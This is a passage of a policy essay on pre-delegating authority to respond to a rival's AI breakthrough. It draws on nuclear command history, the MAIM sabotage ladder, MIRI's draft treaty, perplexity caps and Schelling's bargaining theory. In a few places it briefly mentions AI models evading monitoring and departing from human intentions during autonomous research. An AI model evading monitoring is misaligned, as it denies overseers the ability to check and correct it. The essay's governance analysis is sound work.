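It is also unclear what Savitsky was allowed to do. According to the National Security Archive (2012), captains had oral instructions to use the nuclear torpedo if the Americans attacked and holed the hull. Svetlana Savranskaya, a historian at the Archive, has said that two other officers would have had to confirm an order to fire. Nobody had holed B-59, so firing would have been unauthorized under either account, but Savitsky might have believed he was already at war. A captain who believed that could have used a weapon without authority while thinking he had it.

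### Can good organisations prevent these accidents?

In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), Sagan uses the history of American nuclear close calls to compare two theories of accidents. The sociologist Charles Perrow developed one of them, normal accident theory, after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. He argued that serious accidents will eventually happen in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled. In a complex system, parts can affect each other in ways the designers did not foresee. Tight coupling means that one failure leads to the next before anyone can step in.

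Sagan argues that safeguards can increase the danger. Each one adds parts that can interact, supposedly separate backups may fail together, and people may take more risks because they trust the backup. In January 1968 a B-52 carrying four hydrogen bombs crashed near Thule, in Greenland. One of its tasks was to watch the American early-warning radar there, so that if commanders lost contact with the radar, they could tell a Soviet attack from a broken communications link. None of the bombs produced a nuclear explosion, but such an explosion could have destroyed the radar and looked like the start of a Soviet attack, the kind of false alarm the aircraft was meant to prevent.

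Sagan also doubts that military organisations learn enough from close calls, because secrecy and fear of blame get in the way. The events of October 1962 support him. While Maultsby was still missing, another U-2 took off for the North Pole on the same route, and McNamara had to order its recall. The Air Force never published its investigation, and its unit history calls Maultsby's flight "100 per cent successful". The Soviet submarine commanders tried to keep the B-59 story quiet for almost forty years.

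High-reliability theory is more optimistic. Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and other researchers studied organisations such as aircraft carriers and air traffic control, which do dangerous work with few accidents. They credited leaders who put safety first, backup systems, constant training and a culture that lets people close to a problem act on it. Sagan's fair summary of their view, quoted in *High reliability organizations* (2019), is that well-designed organisations "can compensate for well-known human frailties". A supporter could point out that on 27 October the American pilots held their fire and somebody on B-59 seems to have calmed the captain.

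The optimistic findings are hard to apply to nuclear delegation. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) argues that such findings have limited use for complex, high-risk systems. A carrier crew launches and recovers aircraft every day and soon learns of its mistakes. A general with delegated nuclear authority can rehearse but has no real launch decisions to learn from. Reliability also differs from safety, since a missile force that launches promptly on every order is reliable but makes a mistaken order more dangerous.

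But Sagan's theory is hard to disprove, because it gives no figure for how often accidents should happen and its supporters can attribute any number of safe years to luck. His evidence is more useful for showing how safeguards fail than for measuring the risk.

Feaver describes a related "paradox of control", in which tighter restrictions give subordinates more reason to find ways around them, often without telling anyone. An officer from one of the destroyers hunting B-59 recalled in 2002 that his crew resented being limited to practice depth charges, so they dropped hand grenades as well. The grenades would have made the signal to surface sound even more like an attack to the men inside the submarine.

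### Coded locks

A permissive action link (PAL) is a lock that keeps a nuclear weapon from working until someone enters the right code. It protects against thieves, allied troops who take a weapon without permission, and American crews who have a weapon but no valid order. It does not prevent accidental detonation in a crash or fire; separate safety devices are meant to do that.

American concern began in Europe, where inspectors around 1960 found allied aircraft on alert with American nuclear bombs aboard and a single American sentry guarding them. The Joint Chiefs of Staff resisted putting locks on the weapons, arguing that no single device could increase both safety and readiness. President Kennedy overruled them and, in the White House's *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160* (1962), decided to buy locks for all nuclear weapons assigned to NATO commands, including those held by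 American forces. The services later saw an advantage in the locks, because locked weapons could be moved out of their bunkers in a crisis without their owners losing control of them.

In 1974 the defense secretary discovered that many tactical weapons still had no PALs, and fitting them took two more years. Long-range bombers and land-based missiles had coded controls by about 1977. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, later said that Strategic Air Command had set its missiles' unlock codes to eight zeros so that nothing would delay a launch. The Air Force has denied this. If Blair was right, the practice was a clear case of Feaver's paradox.

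The US Navy went without such locks much longer because foreign troops did not handle its weapons, theft at sea was unlikely, and a submarine might never receive the code after an attack. It relied instead on procedures that required many of the crew to cooperate. NTI's *Summary of the 1992 Final Report of the Federal Advisory Committee* (2026) finds good evidence that the Pentagon added coded devices to its missile submarines after that review, finishing in 1996 or 1997, about five years after the Soviet Union dissolved. Britain's Trident submarines still have no PALs, according to UK Defence Journal's *Britain has full operational control over Trident*.

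PALs can't stop a commander who has both the authority and the codes. As Feaver and Geers explain, pre-delegation is for when nobody can reach the president, so the commander must already hold everything needed to give a valid order. That also lets him make an unauthorised order look genuine to everyone below him. Splitting the code between two officers would make it harder for either to go rogue, but it would not help if both believed the same false report.

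The safety of the arrangement then depends on the commander's judgement. In 1957 General Curtis LeMay, the head of Strategic Air Command, told a presidential commission that if he saw Soviet bombers gathering for an attack, he would "knock the shit out of them before they take off the ground". The instructions Eisenhower later approved allowed a response only to an actual attack.

A plan to disrupt a rival's AI project could avoid this weakness. The head of government would still be reachable, so a cyber command could prepare the operation and keep it locked until that leader supplied the final code.

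### What the absence of misuse can show

Feaver and Geers write that up to seven senior commanders held nuclear authority between the Eisenhower and Ford administrations, and that the United States reportedly planned to revoke at least some of it in 1976. Counting from 1956, that gives about 20 years without unauthorised use. If the risk was the same every year and each year was independent of the others, then:

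chance of no event in *n* years = (1 − yearly risk)^*n*

| Yearly risk of unauthorised use | Chance of 20 years without it |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 98% |
| 1% | 82% |
| 5% | 36% |
| 14% | 5% |

The record is evidence against a yearly risk above 14%, which would have produced 20 years without an unauthorised use less than one time in 20. But the record fits a yearly risk of 1% almost as well as a risk of 0.1%. The difference matters because a 1% yearly risk means an 18% chance of at least one unauthorised use over 20 years. Ruling out a 1% risk with the same confidence would take about 300 years without an unauthorised use.

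If American delegation lasted until 1988, as Blair's research suggests it may have, the longer record lowers the limit only from 14% to about 9%. Delegation may have lasted longer still. Knight-Boyle (2025) notes in *All the King's Weapons* that US guidance in 2024 reaffirmed the president as the sole authority over nuclear use. That doesn't rule out delegation, because presidential control was already the policy in 1948 and Eisenhower still delegated.

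Counting each commander separately doesn't improve the estimate either. Seven commanders over 20 years make 140 commander-years, which limits the risk to about 2% a year for each commander, but the combined limit for all seven is still 14% a year.

The assumption of equal risk every year is also generous, because the danger was concentrated in crises. If only five crises in those 20 years put commanders under real pressure, and none of them produced an event, that record would rule out only a risk above about 45% per crisis at the same level of confidence.

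The close calls of 1962 are a reason to doubt the lowest estimates, but no one can derive a reliable estimate of the risk from them. *Nuclear Weapons Safety and Trident*, a study from Stanford's CISAC, concluded that no one could reliably calculate even the chance of a serious weapons accident, which is mostly an engineering question. The chance that a frightened officer will misread events is even harder to estimate.

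The American record also includes no case in which a commander had to decide whether the conditions in Eisenhower's instructions had been met, because the Soviet Union never launched the kind of major attack the instructions described. An official with delegated authority to respond to a rival's AI breakthrough could face a similar decision each time an ambiguous intelligence report arrived.

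## What red lines and escalation ladders have been proposed against AI projects?

An official with advance authority to respond to a rival's AI breakthrough would need to know which events count as one and which responses are allowed. The fullest public answer is in *Superintelligence Strategy*, a March 2025 paper by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google CEO Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, then CEO of Scale AI. The paper sets out Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) and a sample escalation ladder. Its main critics want states to step in much earlier, preferably under a treaty.

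### The MAIM ladder

The lowest rung is espionage. It does no damage to a rival's project, but every higher rung depends on it because a state can't disrupt work it hasn't found. Next comes covert sabotage, which slows a training run or weakens the finished model, ideally without the developer noticing the interference. The third rung is an overt cyberattack, which disrupts work at a data centre in a way the victim would recognise as an attack. The fourth is a physical attack, which damages the data centre or its power supply. Hendrycks and colleagues consider physical attacks "likely unnecessary" but expect some leaders to contemplate them if milder steps fail. The top rung is broader hostilities, including simultaneous attacks on many data centres and threats against targets unrelated to AI.

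The ladder also lists the theft of model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) alongside covert sabotage. This is odd because theft leaves the rival's copy intact. It helps the thief catch up, and may leave two states with the dangerous model instead of one.

Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to make the escalation ladder known in advance. Nuclear rivals mapped the steps towards a launch to limit misunderstandings, and AI powers could do the same. If both governments understand that a cyberattack on an AI project is a limited response to that project, the victim is less likely to mistake it for the start of a war. Abecassis, in his essay for MIRI, also argues that a ladder gives the rival several chances to back down and lets a state that is unsure whether its milder options will work try them before turning to harsher ones.

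Covert sabotage is a poor way to warn a rival, because it works best while the developer blames bad luck. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the risk of sabotage can deter a state even if nobody can trace a particular attack. That seems right about a general fear of sabotage, but they also want states to communicate rising discomfort through escalating interventions, which works only if the rival notices them. The first unmistakable warning might therefore be an overt cyberattack, which is already some way up the escalation ladder.

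Several of the paper's other recommendations would help keep a conflict on the lower rungs. States would develop better cyber options so that leaders had less reason to resort to bombing, and would build large data centres far from cities to protect civilians if the sites were bombed. Rivals would use the threat of sabotage to demand inspections, which could show that a data centre was only running consumer services. They might eventually agree on joint off-switches for AI projects. The paper also calls for controls on chip smuggling, because a published escalation ladder does little to restrain an extremist group or a reckless regime.

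### The recursion line

The paper's main candidate for a red line is an intelligence recursion. Hendrycks and colleagues imagine 10,000 copies of an AI that does world-class research at 100 times human speed, which in theory would equal a million researchers. They assume the real gain would be far smaller, but even a tenfold speed-up would fit a decade of AI development into a year.

Hendrycks later gave a more concrete version in a post on X, which Abecassis quotes. His example of a red line was a fleet of thousands of AIs doing fully automated AI research.

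The paper also contains broader tests. It warns that a state can expect sabotage if any rival believes its project poses an unacceptable risk, which could cover much more than a recursion. An appendix names three capabilities that should guide policy: highly sophisticated cyberattacks, expert-level virology and fully autonomous AI research. The conclusion describes a hoped-for slow recursion under international supervision, with the benefits shared. So the forbidden act is in effect a recursion that one state runs by itself, and an intelligence service would have to find out whether the research was autonomous, how fast it was going and who was supervising it.

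In their chapter on deterrence, Hendrycks and colleagues do not say who would decide to attack, for example a head of government, a cabinet or the commander of a cyber force. They set no standard of evidence, require no waiting period between rungs and make no step automatic. Elsewhere they call defining escalation thresholds a "wicked problem", meaning an open-ended problem whose attempted solutions tend to create new difficulties.

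MAIM as published is therefore a threat with a list of possible responses. A government could adopt all of it and still leave every decision to its leader when the time comes. It could also turn the list into standing orders, but would have to write the hardest parts itself.

### Drawing the line earlier

Abecassis objects that a recursion line leaves almost no margin for error, because so little separates acceptable work from catastrophe. The AI systems involved might be doing ordinary software development shortly before they cross the line, and might soon afterwards produce something like a cyberweapon that can disable a nuclear arsenal.

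He compares the small steps a developer could take toward the line with the "salami slicing" familiar from Ukraine and Taiwan. For example, AI might do half of a laboratory's research in January, 80% in June and 97% in December, while a few employees still sign off on experiments they barely read. The laboratory would never have become fully autonomous, and there would be no clear month in which it crossed the line.

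Moving the red line back slightly, from running a recursion to building a model capable of one, does not help much. AI abilities tend to improve together, so a company that trains a better programming model will probably also get a better AI researcher. Developers have trouble predicting how good their next model will be at a given task, and they can make a finished model considerably more capable by training it further or giving it better software to work with. A foreign government would have to judge all this from a distance, partly by interpreting what it overhears from the developers.

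Inspections would make monitoring easier, but Abecassis argues that MAIM's way of getting them is circular. The threat of sabotage is supposed to force the rival to accept inspectors, but the threat is weak if nobody can tell without inspectors whether the rival has crossed the line. A state could avoid this problem by threatening assets with no clear connection to dangerous AI, but Abecassis calls this a form of blackmail that states would have reason to resist.

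His alternative is to draw the line at the physical inputs, either the fabrication of advanced chips or their concentration in large data centres. Both are much easier to monitor than the work of a research team. But states would then be trying to prevent advanced AI altogether, which would delay its benefits along with its dangers. The United States and China also have large AI data centres already, so a threat tied to existing ones would require both countries to stop something they are doing, which is usually harder than dissuading a state from starting.

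Hendrycks and Khoja replied in September 2025. Besides disputing how fast a recursion would go, they argued that deterrence doesn't need precise lines, since laws constrain people even when they use deliberately vague words such as "reasonable". They agree that a line at "AGI" would be too empty to influence anyone, but expect rivals to clarify a vague line through continuing talks. If talks fail, they argue, early acts of sabotage would show the rival that it had gone too far. They also accept that a recursion may prove too close to superintelligence to serve as a line, in which case inspections and other verification could support earlier lines with wider safety margins.

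The legal comparison is not very convincing. "Reasonable" works in law because a court can hear both sides and settle what it meant, whereas two rival governments would each judge their own case. American ambiguity about cyberattacks on the power grid is also a weak precedent, because a recursion, unlike a national blackout, might go unnoticed outside a laboratory.

The concession about earlier red lines is more important, because it brings the two sides quite close. Both would welcome lines that inspectors could check, but they disagree about whether the threat of sabotage can get the inspectors in. Whether that threat would be credible is a separate problem.

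An ambiguous red line may be useful for keeping a rival guessing, but it also makes it harder for a government to decide its response in advance, because a cyber commander with delegated authority needs to know exactly when to act. The government would need a second, more exact version for its own officials, much as Eisenhower's commanders needed examples of what counted as a major attack. If the two versions differed, a rival could comply with the public one and still trigger the response.

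### Putting enforcement inside a treaty

In a 2023 *TIME* magazine article, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI, proposed a red line that a project would cross much earlier in its development. He called for an international agreement to shut down all large clusters of AI chips, track every chip sold and cap the computing power used to train any AI system. The cap would fall as training became more efficient, with no exceptions for governments or militaries. If intelligence showed that a country outside the agreement was building a cluster, the members should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". The trigger in this proposal is the construction of a large cluster, which is much easier to see than a change in how a laboratory does research.

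Researchers at MIRI have since worked out how such an agreement might operate. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, compared four possible futures and preferred one in which countries work together to build the means to halt AI development. They judged the risk of war to be low in that future and high in one where rivals restrain each other with threats of sabotage. Mutual sabotage would also require the leading projects to be secure enough to keep terrorists out while still leaving rival states able to monitor and sabotage them.

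*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), published that November, sets out a full draft treaty. It would ban any training run above 10^24 FLOP, the number of basic arithmetic operations used in training, and require approval and monitoring for runs above 10^22. Post-training, the further training of an existing model, would be capped at 10^23 FLOP. The ban is set well below the current frontier, since the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 had already used about four times the permitted amount. Countries could keep using the models they had.

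Any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, would have to move to a monitored facility. An H100 can perform roughly 10^15 operations a second, so 16 of them working at half speed would take about two weeks to reach 10^22 FLOP and about four years to reach 10^24. A small hidden cluster could therefore evade the monitoring rule fairly easily, but it could evade the ban only if its owner was very patient or had many such clusters working together.

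An Executive Council, at first just the United States and China, would govern the agreement by unanimous consent and oversee a technical body. According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), the head of that body could change the training thresholds in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days without the council's approval. The body could also pause a training run if it found something alarming. Both powers are limited forms of pre-delegation.

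The draft also contains something close to an automatic trigger. If the technical body concludes that it can't verify what a set of chips is doing, the owner must switch them off. The trigger isn't fully automatic because a person still has to reach that conclusion.

The use of force is much less automatic. A state accused of a violation would have five days to respond to an inquiry, and the council could then demand more monitoring, take away hardware or call for sanctions. *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a version of the agreement that accompanied a 2025 book on superintelligence, says this dispute process is meant to avoid unnecessary "Protective Actions".

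Under Article XII, members with credible evidence that someone is trying to build superintelligence could impose trade restrictions and visa bans, go to the UN Security Council and, as a last resort, carry out targeted cyber or military operations. They could use force only in an emergency or after trying the alternatives. They would also have to explain themselves publicly, limit the harm to others and stop once the project stopped. The council would review afterwards whether the attack had been necessary and proportionate. Abecassis has therefore described the agreement as a defensive military coalition.

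The MIRI draft treaty also sets out an escalation ladder, but its lower rungs are open and peaceful, unlike the secret, hostile ones in MAIM. MAIM's ladder doesn't include sanctions or diplomacy. The treaty provides for both verification and a threat of force, which answers the objection by Hendrycks and colleagues in *Superintelligence Strategy* that a moratorium would be toothless without them.

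The agreement is weakest in a dispute between its two founding members. If the council must be unanimous to confirm a violation, China and the United States could each block a finding against itself. Each could still act alone under Article XII on evidence it considered credible, which would put them in roughly the same position as under MAIM, though with many more inspectors on the ground. A government would have to give 12 months' notice before leaving the agreement, and that notice would be an unusually clear warning.

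*New AI safety treaty paper out* instead describes an international network of AI safety institutes that could pause development above a computing threshold if audits found unacceptable risks. None of these agreements is close to adoption. Scher, Abecassis and Barnett (2026) republished the MIRI proposal under the same title in July 2026 and still acknowledged that the political will for it did not exist.

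### Which thresholds could an outsider measure?

Computing power has the advantage of being physical. Frontier training takes thousands of expensive, specialised chips that come from a handful of factories, and the data centres that house them use a lot of electricity. Scher and colleagues note that power use, heat and network traffic also give some clues about what happens inside. But an outsider can judge a data centre's size much more easily than its purpose. They think states would need some combination of inspectors, tamper-proof cameras and monitoring devices on the chips to be reasonably sure that nobody was doing forbidden training.

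Even then, counting training operations would miss some of the danger. Better algorithms get more capability out of the same computation, so a fixed limit allows more capable models every year unless someone lowers it or restricts the research. Verifying that an existing model isn't doing dangerous research is also much harder than verifying that nobody is training a new one. Scher and colleagues were not very worried about this in August 2025, because the models of the time did not seem capable of advancing superintelligence much. That view is harder to hold now that METR credits AI with most of a rough doubling in Anthropic's pace of progress. Recursive self-improvement could begin with models that a laboratory already has, and reach the training limit only when the laboratory trained a large successor.

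A red line at autonomous research would directly target the danger, but such research is very hard to observe. METR could estimate Anthropic's speed-up only within a wide range, and a foreign intelligence service studying a secret project would probably do worse.

Dangerous capabilities are easier to test for in a public model, since anyone with access can give it hacking or virology problems. A government can't test a rival's secret models, which are the ones it would worry about. A model's failure on a test also proves little if the developer could improve the model later. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that militaries want capabilities such as advanced hacking, so a red line between two governments would ban something both were probably trying to acquire.

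### The perplexity debate

In late November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested another measure. Perplexity captures how well a model predicts text. The model reads a passage and, at each point, assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. Its loss is the average of the negative logarithm of the probabilities it gave to the tokens that actually came next:

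loss = −average of ln(probability given to the actual next token)

perplexity = e^loss

Pachocki proposed that AI companies adopt common limits based on perplexity and other measurements. Each company would promise not to pass a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a certain milestone. Lower perplexity is better, and a model that always gave the correct token a probability of one in eight would have a perplexity of 8.

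On 30 November Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run OpenAI, backed the idea in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that broke it. These are much the same gaps as in the MAIM ladder, though here the companies would restrain themselves and no state would threaten anyone.

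Four days later, Anthropic's chief science officer replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Kaplan welcomed the proposal and published Anthropic's own figures, but objected that perplexity measures only the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. It leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which the model learns from rewards to solve problems, write code and behave as an assistant.

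Models with similar loss can differ widely in capability. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report on Anthropic's reply, gives Kaplan's examples from OpenAI's models. GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal measure of general capability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149, so a limit on loss would have stopped the weaker model first.

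Kaplan also thinks companies could easily cheat by changing their training so that the loss looked worse while the model stayed just as capable. A limit might make AI more dangerous, because companies would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which he considers more likely to produce models that depart from human intentions. Besides loss, he would track a model's overall capability after training, its ability to evade monitoring and how much AI is speeding up AI research.

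In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov tried to measure how much progress a cap on perplexity would miss. Among models whose weights anyone can download, those with the same perplexity still improved 52% as fast as the best models overall (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). If the same held for the leading companies, a cap could at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov is unsure that it would hold, especially if the cap left companies with no other way to improve.

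Perplexity has one advantage over computing power. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentator from METR points out that much of the acceleration in AI research seems to come from using computation more efficiently. A limit on computation would miss those gains, but perplexity would reflect those made in the first stage of training.

Perplexity looks like a poor red line between rival states, though. To measure it, an outsider would need the model as it was before reinforcement learning, which companies rarely release, or would have to trust the developer's own figures. OpenAI hesitated to publish its numbers because they gave competitors a clearer picture of its position. A state racing in secret for superintelligence would have far stronger reasons to hide its numbers or make them look worse.

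| Possible red line | What a rival could see without the developer's help | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Chip fabrication | The main factories and their suppliers | Chips that already exist |
| Computing power | Large data centres and their electricity use | More efficient training and research by existing models |
| Autonomous research | Very little without spies | A gradual approach with nominal human approval |
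| Dangerous capabilities | The abilities of released models | Secret models and later improvements |
| Perplexity | Almost nothing about secret models | Gains from reinforcement learning |

The red lines that outsiders can see most clearly are also the furthest from the danger. This is a serious problem for an automatic trigger, which needs an event that officials can recognise without much argument. A new data centre is easy to recognise, but it may serve ordinary customers, and attacking it for its size alone would be very hard to justify. A recursion would be a better reason to act, but officials would have to infer it from incomplete evidence and would sometimes be wrong.

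A government could respond differently to the two kinds of evidence. Discovering a large undeclared cluster might automatically trigger more intelligence collection and a demand for inspection, both of which the government could drop if the cluster turned out to be harmless. Sabotage would require separate evidence of a recursion and a fresh decision by the head of government. Demanding inspection would be worthwhile even if the rival refused, because officials could observe the refusal.

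## Would a response fixed in advance deter a rival?

A response fixed in advance might deter a rival as well as save time. A rival may never cross a line if it knows that doing so will bring sabotage or sanctions, and that nobody can talk the other government out of responding.

### Giving up a choice

The theory behind this hope comes from *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956), in which the economist Thomas Schelling argued that a bargainer can gain power by giving up some of his own choices. Suppose a house is worth $20,000 to a buyer, and the seller knows it. The buyer says he won't pay more than $16,000, but the seller doesn't believe him, because the buyer would still gain $1,000 by paying $19,000. The buyer then makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he will forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Any higher price now leaves him worse off than walking away, so a seller who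 would rather have $16,000 than no sale must accept it.

Many threats have the buyer's original problem. Once a threat has failed to deter, carrying it out may hurt the threatener and achieve nothing, and the rival can see this in advance. Under certain conditions, the threatener can avoid this problem by visibly giving up the choice of whether to carry out the threat.

A commitment can deter a rival only if the rival knows about it, so Eisenhower's secret instructions to his commanders could not have deterred Moscow in this way. Schelling imagines two people bargaining by post who each sign a binding final offer before the other's letter arrives, which makes a sale impossible. News can also fail to reach the right person inside a government. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that in an AI standoff, as in nuclear crises, there is always someone who doesn't get the word.

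The rival also has to believe the commitment, so Schelling advises leaving as little room for judgement as possible. For example, in 1950 the American agency running the Marshall Plan said it would give more aid to countries with sound policies and less to the others. The basic allotments were themselves a matter of judgement, so nobody could have checked whether the agency had kept its word, and the threat was not very plausible. Schelling thought threats should be tied to visible acts, even harmless ones, so that a threat would punish carrying a weapon rather than intending to use it.

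Finally, the rival must still be able to comply and must gain something by it. Schelling (1960) pointed out in *The Strategy of Conflict* that a threat of destruction may deter only if it comes with an implied promise of safety for those who obey. A state that expects sabotage whether or not it stops has little reason to stop. If the rival began an intelligence recursion before it heard about the trigger, the threat has come too late to deter it. Both governments might then want to cancel the response, but they could not if the trigger were truly automatic.

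### Leaving something to chance

Schelling also described a kind of threat in which the threatened harm doesn't have to be certain. In his example, a driver whose hitchhiker has pulled a gun presses the accelerator to the floor and refuses to slow down until the hitchhiker throws the gun out of the window. At that speed neither of them can be sure of avoiding a crash, even though the driver hasn't promised to cause one. Schelling thought American forces in Europe deterred Moscow partly in this way, because a limited war there might grow into a general war that neither side had chosen.

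Schelling's idea of a threat that leaves something to chance requires the danger to be at least partly outside the threatener's control. A leader who says only that he may act still controls the decision, so his rival can guess that he will choose not to. Governments that want to keep a rival guessing about sabotage therefore can't create this kind of risk through vagueness alone. But an attack on a nuclear power's data centres would create it, because the conflict could escalate regardless of what either government intended.

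He put the idea into a simple model. Let *p* be the chance that a violation brings the response. The rival gains 1 unit from a violation that goes unpunished and loses *X* units if the response comes. The threatener gains 1 unit if the rival complies and loses *Y* units if the response goes off by mistake. The chance of such a mistake is *a* times *p*, since a dog more likely to bite burglars is also more likely to bite visitors. The threat deters, and is worth making, if:

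1 / (1 + *X*) < *p* < 1 / (*a*(1 + *Y*))

If, for illustration, *X* = 4 and *Y* = 9, the response must follow more than 20% of violations to deter the rival.

| Mistaken responses as a share of *p* (*a*) | Highest *p* worth threatening | Range that deters and is worth the risk |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100% | 20% to 100% |
| 25% | 40% | 20% to 40% |
| 50% | 20% | None |

In the middle row, threatening a 30% chance of a response is worthwhile, but threatening a certain response is not, because it would go off by mistake too often. Schelling advised threatening the smallest risk that still deters. An automatic trigger pushes *p* close to 100%, so it suits only violations that officials can identify very reliably, which rules out a recursion in a secret laboratory.

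### The seven conditions

In an essay for MIRI, Abecassis lists seven conditions for successful deterrence. He applied them to MAIM as a whole, but they also show how much a government would gain by fixing its response in advance.

| Condition | Does fixing the response help? |
|---|---|
| The rival can't take the unwanted action without crossing the red line | No. An exact line may be easier to get around |
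| The deterring state can monitor the line | No |
| It can communicate the line clearly | Yes, if it publishes the rule |
| Its ability to respond is credible | Slightly, if it also prepares and rehearses the response |
| Its will to respond is credible | Yes |
| The threatened cost exceeds what the rival could gain | Only by making the cost more likely |
| The rival responds to costs and benefits | No |

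Committing in advance mainly makes a state's will to act more credible, which matters less for sabotage than for punishment. A government that fears domination would still have a strong reason to sabotage a rival's recursion after it had begun, since successful sabotage would remove the danger. Its main reason to hesitate would be fear of retaliation. Attacking the rival's other assets as punishment would not directly stop the recursion, so the credibility of that threat depends much more on a prior commitment.

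Commitment also cannot make up for a weak response. Suppose a rival thinks that a violation has a 50% chance of bringing sabotage, and that sabotage has a 25% chance of working. It faces a 12.5% chance of losing its project. Making the response certain raises that to 25%, which might not discourage a state that hoped to dominate the world or feared that someone else would.

The last condition may be the hardest to judge. Abecassis notes that leaders are often risk-averse, which would favour deterrence, but that fear of a rival's superintelligence could make them accept risks they would normally refuse. A government might also let private companies race ahead because it feared that interfering would end the country's chance of winning.

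### Four arrangements that narrowed choice

Governments have limited their own choices in advance to varying degrees, and the most famous case is Perimeter, the Soviet system mentioned earlier. *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) describes how it worked. Once someone had switched it on, it used radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors to look for a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory. If it detected one and then found that it had no communications link to the leadership, it passed launch authority to a lower-level officer in a protected bunker. The detection and the transfer of authority were automatic, but people still decided whether to activate the system and whether to launch.

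Perimeter entered service in the mid-1980s, but the Soviet Union kept it secret, and the Western public learned of it only in 1993, after the Soviet Union had collapsed. Perimeter therefore did not meet Schelling's condition that the rival must know about the commitment. Valery Yarynich, a Soviet officer who worked on the system, later argued that it had a different use, because a leader who trusted it to retaliate could wait to see whether a warning was false instead of launching at once.

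North Korea published its commitment in a law of September 2022, which provides that if an attack endangers the command of its nuclear forces, a nuclear strike will follow "automatically and immediately" under a plan drawn up beforehand. A person or a machine would still have to judge that the command system was in danger, and outsiders don't know what orders or equipment support the law. In other circumstances Kim Jong Un keeps sole command and may use nuclear weapons if he judges that an attack is approaching. South Korea nevertheless kept its plans for striking the North's leadership, and in April 2023 it agreed with Washington to set up a new group for consulting on nuclear planning. Nobody had attacked Kim before the law either, so the lack of an attack since then doesn't show that the law deters one.

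China's Anti-Secession Law of March 2005 requires the state to act but defines the conditions loosely. The state "shall" use non-peaceful means if separatists bring about Taiwan's secession, if major incidents occur that would entail secession, or if the possibilities for peaceful reunification are exhausted. China's cabinet and its Central Military Commission decide on those means, and the law does not define a major incident or when the possibilities for reunification count as exhausted. Huge crowds protested in Taipei that month, and European governments shelved a plan to end their arms embargo on China partly because of the law. Taiwan has not formally declared independence, but it had not done so before 2005 either, and American opposition also discouraged it. In 2006 President Chen Shui-bian announced that the island's unification council would "cease to function", avoiding the word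 "abolish". Beijing condemned the move but did not use force.

The snapback of UN sanctions on Iran came closest to a real automatic trigger. Under a 2015 Security Council resolution, a party to the Iran nuclear deal could report a serious breach. The old sanctions would then return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted, and any permanent member could veto that. Russia and China therefore could not use their vetoes to protect Iran from the sanctions. Britain, France and Germany reported a breach on 28 August 2025, and the sanctions returned a month later.

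The three governments had full discretion over whether to start the process. Iran had been exceeding the deal's limits since 2019, but they waited until the mechanism was less than two months from expiring. They also offered to delay the sanctions if Iran restored inspectors' access, accounted for its enriched uranium and resumed talks with the United States. Iran did not satisfy them. When the sanctions returned, it recalled its ambassadors from the three capitals, and Russia and China refused to recognise the sanctions. The mechanism restored the legal measures on schedule, but the prospect of it had not kept Iran within the limits.

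Once someone had judged that a breach had occurred, snapback removed the chance to block a response. A government could copy this for AI by having chip export restrictions take effect 30 days after an official finding unless its leader cancelled them. Using the same default for sabotage would be much riskier, because a leader can lift mistaken restrictions but can't undo an attack.

We can't tell from these cases whether an automatic threat is more believable than an ordinary one, because too much else differed between them. Schwartz and Horowitz tested this with survey experiments in Britain. In the first, 800 members of the public read about a Russian invasion of Estonia in 2030 and a vague warning to NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft. They then read a second version, in which Vladimir Putin explicitly threatened a nuclear strike. Half were told that he would make the final decision,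 and half that a computer would.

After the vague warning, 35% of respondents thought Russia would probably use a nuclear weapon if NATO ignored it, compared with 56% after an explicit threat. The explicit threat also reduced support for using missiles and aircraft from 54% to 45%. Automating the response raised the perceived chance of nuclear use by about another 12 percentage points. With automation, 20% strongly opposed crossing Putin's line, compared with 11% when he kept the decision.

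The advantage of automation was less consistent in a second public survey with more cautious wording and in a survey of 117 members of Parliament. Every respondent read that British and American intelligence had confirmed Putin's order, so the experiments didn't test whether a state can prove that its commitment exists. The results are stronger evidence for publishing an explicit threat than for automating it. The experiments also concerned nuclear strikes, and an automatic cyber operation might frighten people much less.

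### Precise lines and vague ones

An explicit threat can still have a vague trigger. Hendrycks and Khoja, who defend some ambiguity, note that tax law is particularly fragile because it is one of the few areas of law that avoids vague standards. People who know exactly where a tax rule stops can arrange their affairs to fall just outside it. IAPS gives the example of NATO, which has not said exactly what a Russian aircraft would have to do before an ally shot it down, but Russia would probably be bolder if it knew that nobody would ever fire.

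Critics of vague lines reply that a rival will test them. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, ask where China would draw the line if the United States moved towards superintelligence gradually. Schelling explained in 1956 that a vague line is weak because, if nobody has defined the limit objectively, both sides will want to agree, when the moment comes, that the rival has not quite reached it.

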